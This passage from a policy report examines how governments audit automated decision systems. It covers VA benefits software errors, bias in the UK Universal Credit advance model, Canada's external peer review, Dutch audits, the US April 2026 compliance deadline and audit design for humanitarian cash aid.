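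VA OIG briefed the department on its findings in March 2025. That month, VA removed from its manual the requirement for a long written explanation, one of the requirements it had been breaching. Shorter explanations may often be good enough, but the change also meant that they no longer counted as errors, even though the letters had not improved. An agency that tracks its error rate should keep a record of changes to the standard as well as to the software. VA planned to correct the other main defects by the end of October 2026.

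MeriTalk reports that the inspector general found the software for automated burial benefits right on 90% of burial allowances and 95% of allowances for a grave plot, but wrong on 79% of claims for transporting the body, about 9,800 in all. It denied some of these too early, when it should have passed them to an employee. A single accuracy figure for burial benefits could have hidden this, so agencies should count errors by type of claim as well as by group.

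### Universal Credit in the United Kingdom

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to choose which requests for Universal Credit advances its staff should check. An advance is a loan to cover the wait for a first benefit payment. In February 2024, the department's own fairness analysis found statistically significant differences in how the model treated people by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned of this in December 2024, when the Guardian reported on documents released under freedom of information law. The department considered the model reasonable and proportionate, and pointed out that a person makes the final decision. It had not yet tested for bias by race, sex or religion.

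The department has also run a limited live test of a model that selects existing Universal Credit claims for review. A test like this can provide evidence that is missing from old records, provided that staff also review randomly selected claims and do not know which claims the model selected. If staff found errors in 30% of the model's selections and 10% of the random ones, the model would be finding errors three times as often as random selection. Staff could also use the random claims to identify errors that the model misses.

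The department already investigates a random sample of claims each year to estimate fraud and error, so it knows how to do this. It should publish the results for each group before it extends the test, because claimants cannot challenge a disparity they have to discover through an information request.

### Review by outsiders

Canada's directive requires outside review before launch. The Government of Canada's guide calls for at least one expert reviewer at Levels II and III, and at least two at Level IV, who write separate reports. Reviewers can come from other public bodies, universities, civil society or companies, and need about five years' relevant experience or an equivalent mix of education and work. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review, at a point when the system is close to finished but can still be repaired.

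The reviewers first check the department's answers to the impact questionnaire. If they find discrepancies, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. This helps prevent a system from being assigned too low an impact level. They then examine the data, fairness, privacy, security and plans for managing risk. They do not have to reproduce the system's outputs, so a review may depend heavily on tests the department ran.

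The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into use. It must also prepare a response for the senior official in charge of the programme, but the guide only encourages it to publish this response. The reviewers cannot block a launch. The department also chooses them and may pay them, which the guide treats as a possible conflict of interest. The guide advises against two departments reviewing each other's work.

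The UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data offers a similar peer review for models that forecast crises, such as displacement or disease outbreaks. Experts from outside the project assess a model's technical quality and the ethics of its proposed use. The review is voluntary, and it suits regional forecasts better than decisions about one family, which also need appeals and individual records.

Public auditors can return to a system years later and demand documents, whereas peer reviewers see it once, usually before anyone depends on it. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms in use across the Dutch government and found that only three met all its basic requirements. In 2024, it counted 433 AI systems in central government. Agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of them, and only 5% were in the public algorithm register.

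A register is useful only if agencies enter their systems and keep the entries up to date. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check still includes claims that the city's own pilot undermined. Under the EU AI Act, public authorities will have to register their use of most high-risk systems, and they may not use one that its supplier has failed to register. But the public will not see the entries for policing, migration and asylum, where people are often least able to find out about a system in any other way.

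### The American deadline of April 2026

The American memorandum M-25-21 gave federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply its minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their answers with their published inventories:

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reported that they had complied | Labor, with one high-impact use; Veterans Affairs, with 90 in operation |
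| Left gaps in the published record | NASA had not finished its monitoring plan or independent review; State gave no appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses |
| Reclassified systems as not high-impact | Energy, for two uses, including Microsoft Copilot; the Environmental Protection Agency, for a records system |
| Waived a requirement | Energy, for the independent review of a document search tool |
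| Published no update | Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services |

The deadline had some effect. Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements, and Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to development. Reclassification may be legitimate, because a general office assistant may have little influence on anyone's rights. But each agency classifies its own systems, runs the checks and grants any waivers, so outsiders have to rely on what it publishes.

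The departments that published nothing include Health and Human Services and Homeland Security, whose decisions are among those that matter most to the public. Health and Human Services contains the agency that runs Medicare and its WISeR pilot. Homeland Security uses a face-matching app to identify people during law enforcement operations. Homeland Security had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but agencies had known of the deadline for a year, and similar requirements dated from March 2024.

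A complete inventory entry is also limited evidence. Veterans Affairs filled in all nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed uses. Its survivors' benefits software had undergone regular quality reviews, but the inspector general found a defect in every decision sampled. Agencies could make the entries more useful by publishing the test results behind them, with the date and software version.

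### Self-assessment and outside audit in humanitarian work

Most aid agencies have no independent inspector for their software. The SAFE AI framework is meant to lead to one in two phases. In the first, organisations apply the framework to their own systems and record their decisions, risks and safeguards on a Transparency Card. They should use the results to decide whether to continue, change, pause or end a system, and repeat the assessment when the system or its setting changes materially.

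Common standards make it harder for an organisation to set itself an easy test and pass it, but the organisation is still judging its own work until someone else inspects its records. McElhinney and colleagues deny that this is self-assessment, because the standards come from outside the organisation and the records are in a form that others can inspect.

The second phase would create an independent audit function, which was still "planned for investment" when the current version of the framework came out in May 2026. McElhinney and colleagues call the first phase "the foundation for that assurance, not assurance itself", so donors should not treat a completed Transparency Card as a certificate.

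Self-assessment is cheaper and faster than an outside audit. Staff can recheck 200 households this month and stop the system next week. The inspector general's team spent October 2024 to January 2026 reviewing decisions VA made between September 2023 and August 2024. A family wrongly suspended from cash aid could not wait that long, so an outside audit cannot replace monthly monitoring.

Outside auditors may also be unable to reach a camp near a front line, and sending household records abroad for them to inspect could put people in danger. Staff know the place and the language, but they may be reluctant to report findings that would embarrass their director. An outside auditor who depends on the agency for next year's contract also has a reason to be lenient, which is why it may be better for a donor or a shared fund to choose and pay the auditor.

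An agency can combine monitoring with independent review by asking an outside auditor to repeat part of its own recheck. Suppose the cash-aid agency finds that 5% of its sampled suspensions were wrong. The auditor takes 100 of the suspensions the agency marked as right, contacts the families through an independent interpreter, and finds that eight were wrong. The estimated error rate is then 5% plus 8% of the remaining 95%, or nearly 13%, which is above the agency's limit of 9%. With only 100 cases, the margin of error is about five points, so the auditor may need to check more. The agency should agree beforehand that the auditor's estimate, rather than its own, will determine whether the system is stopped.
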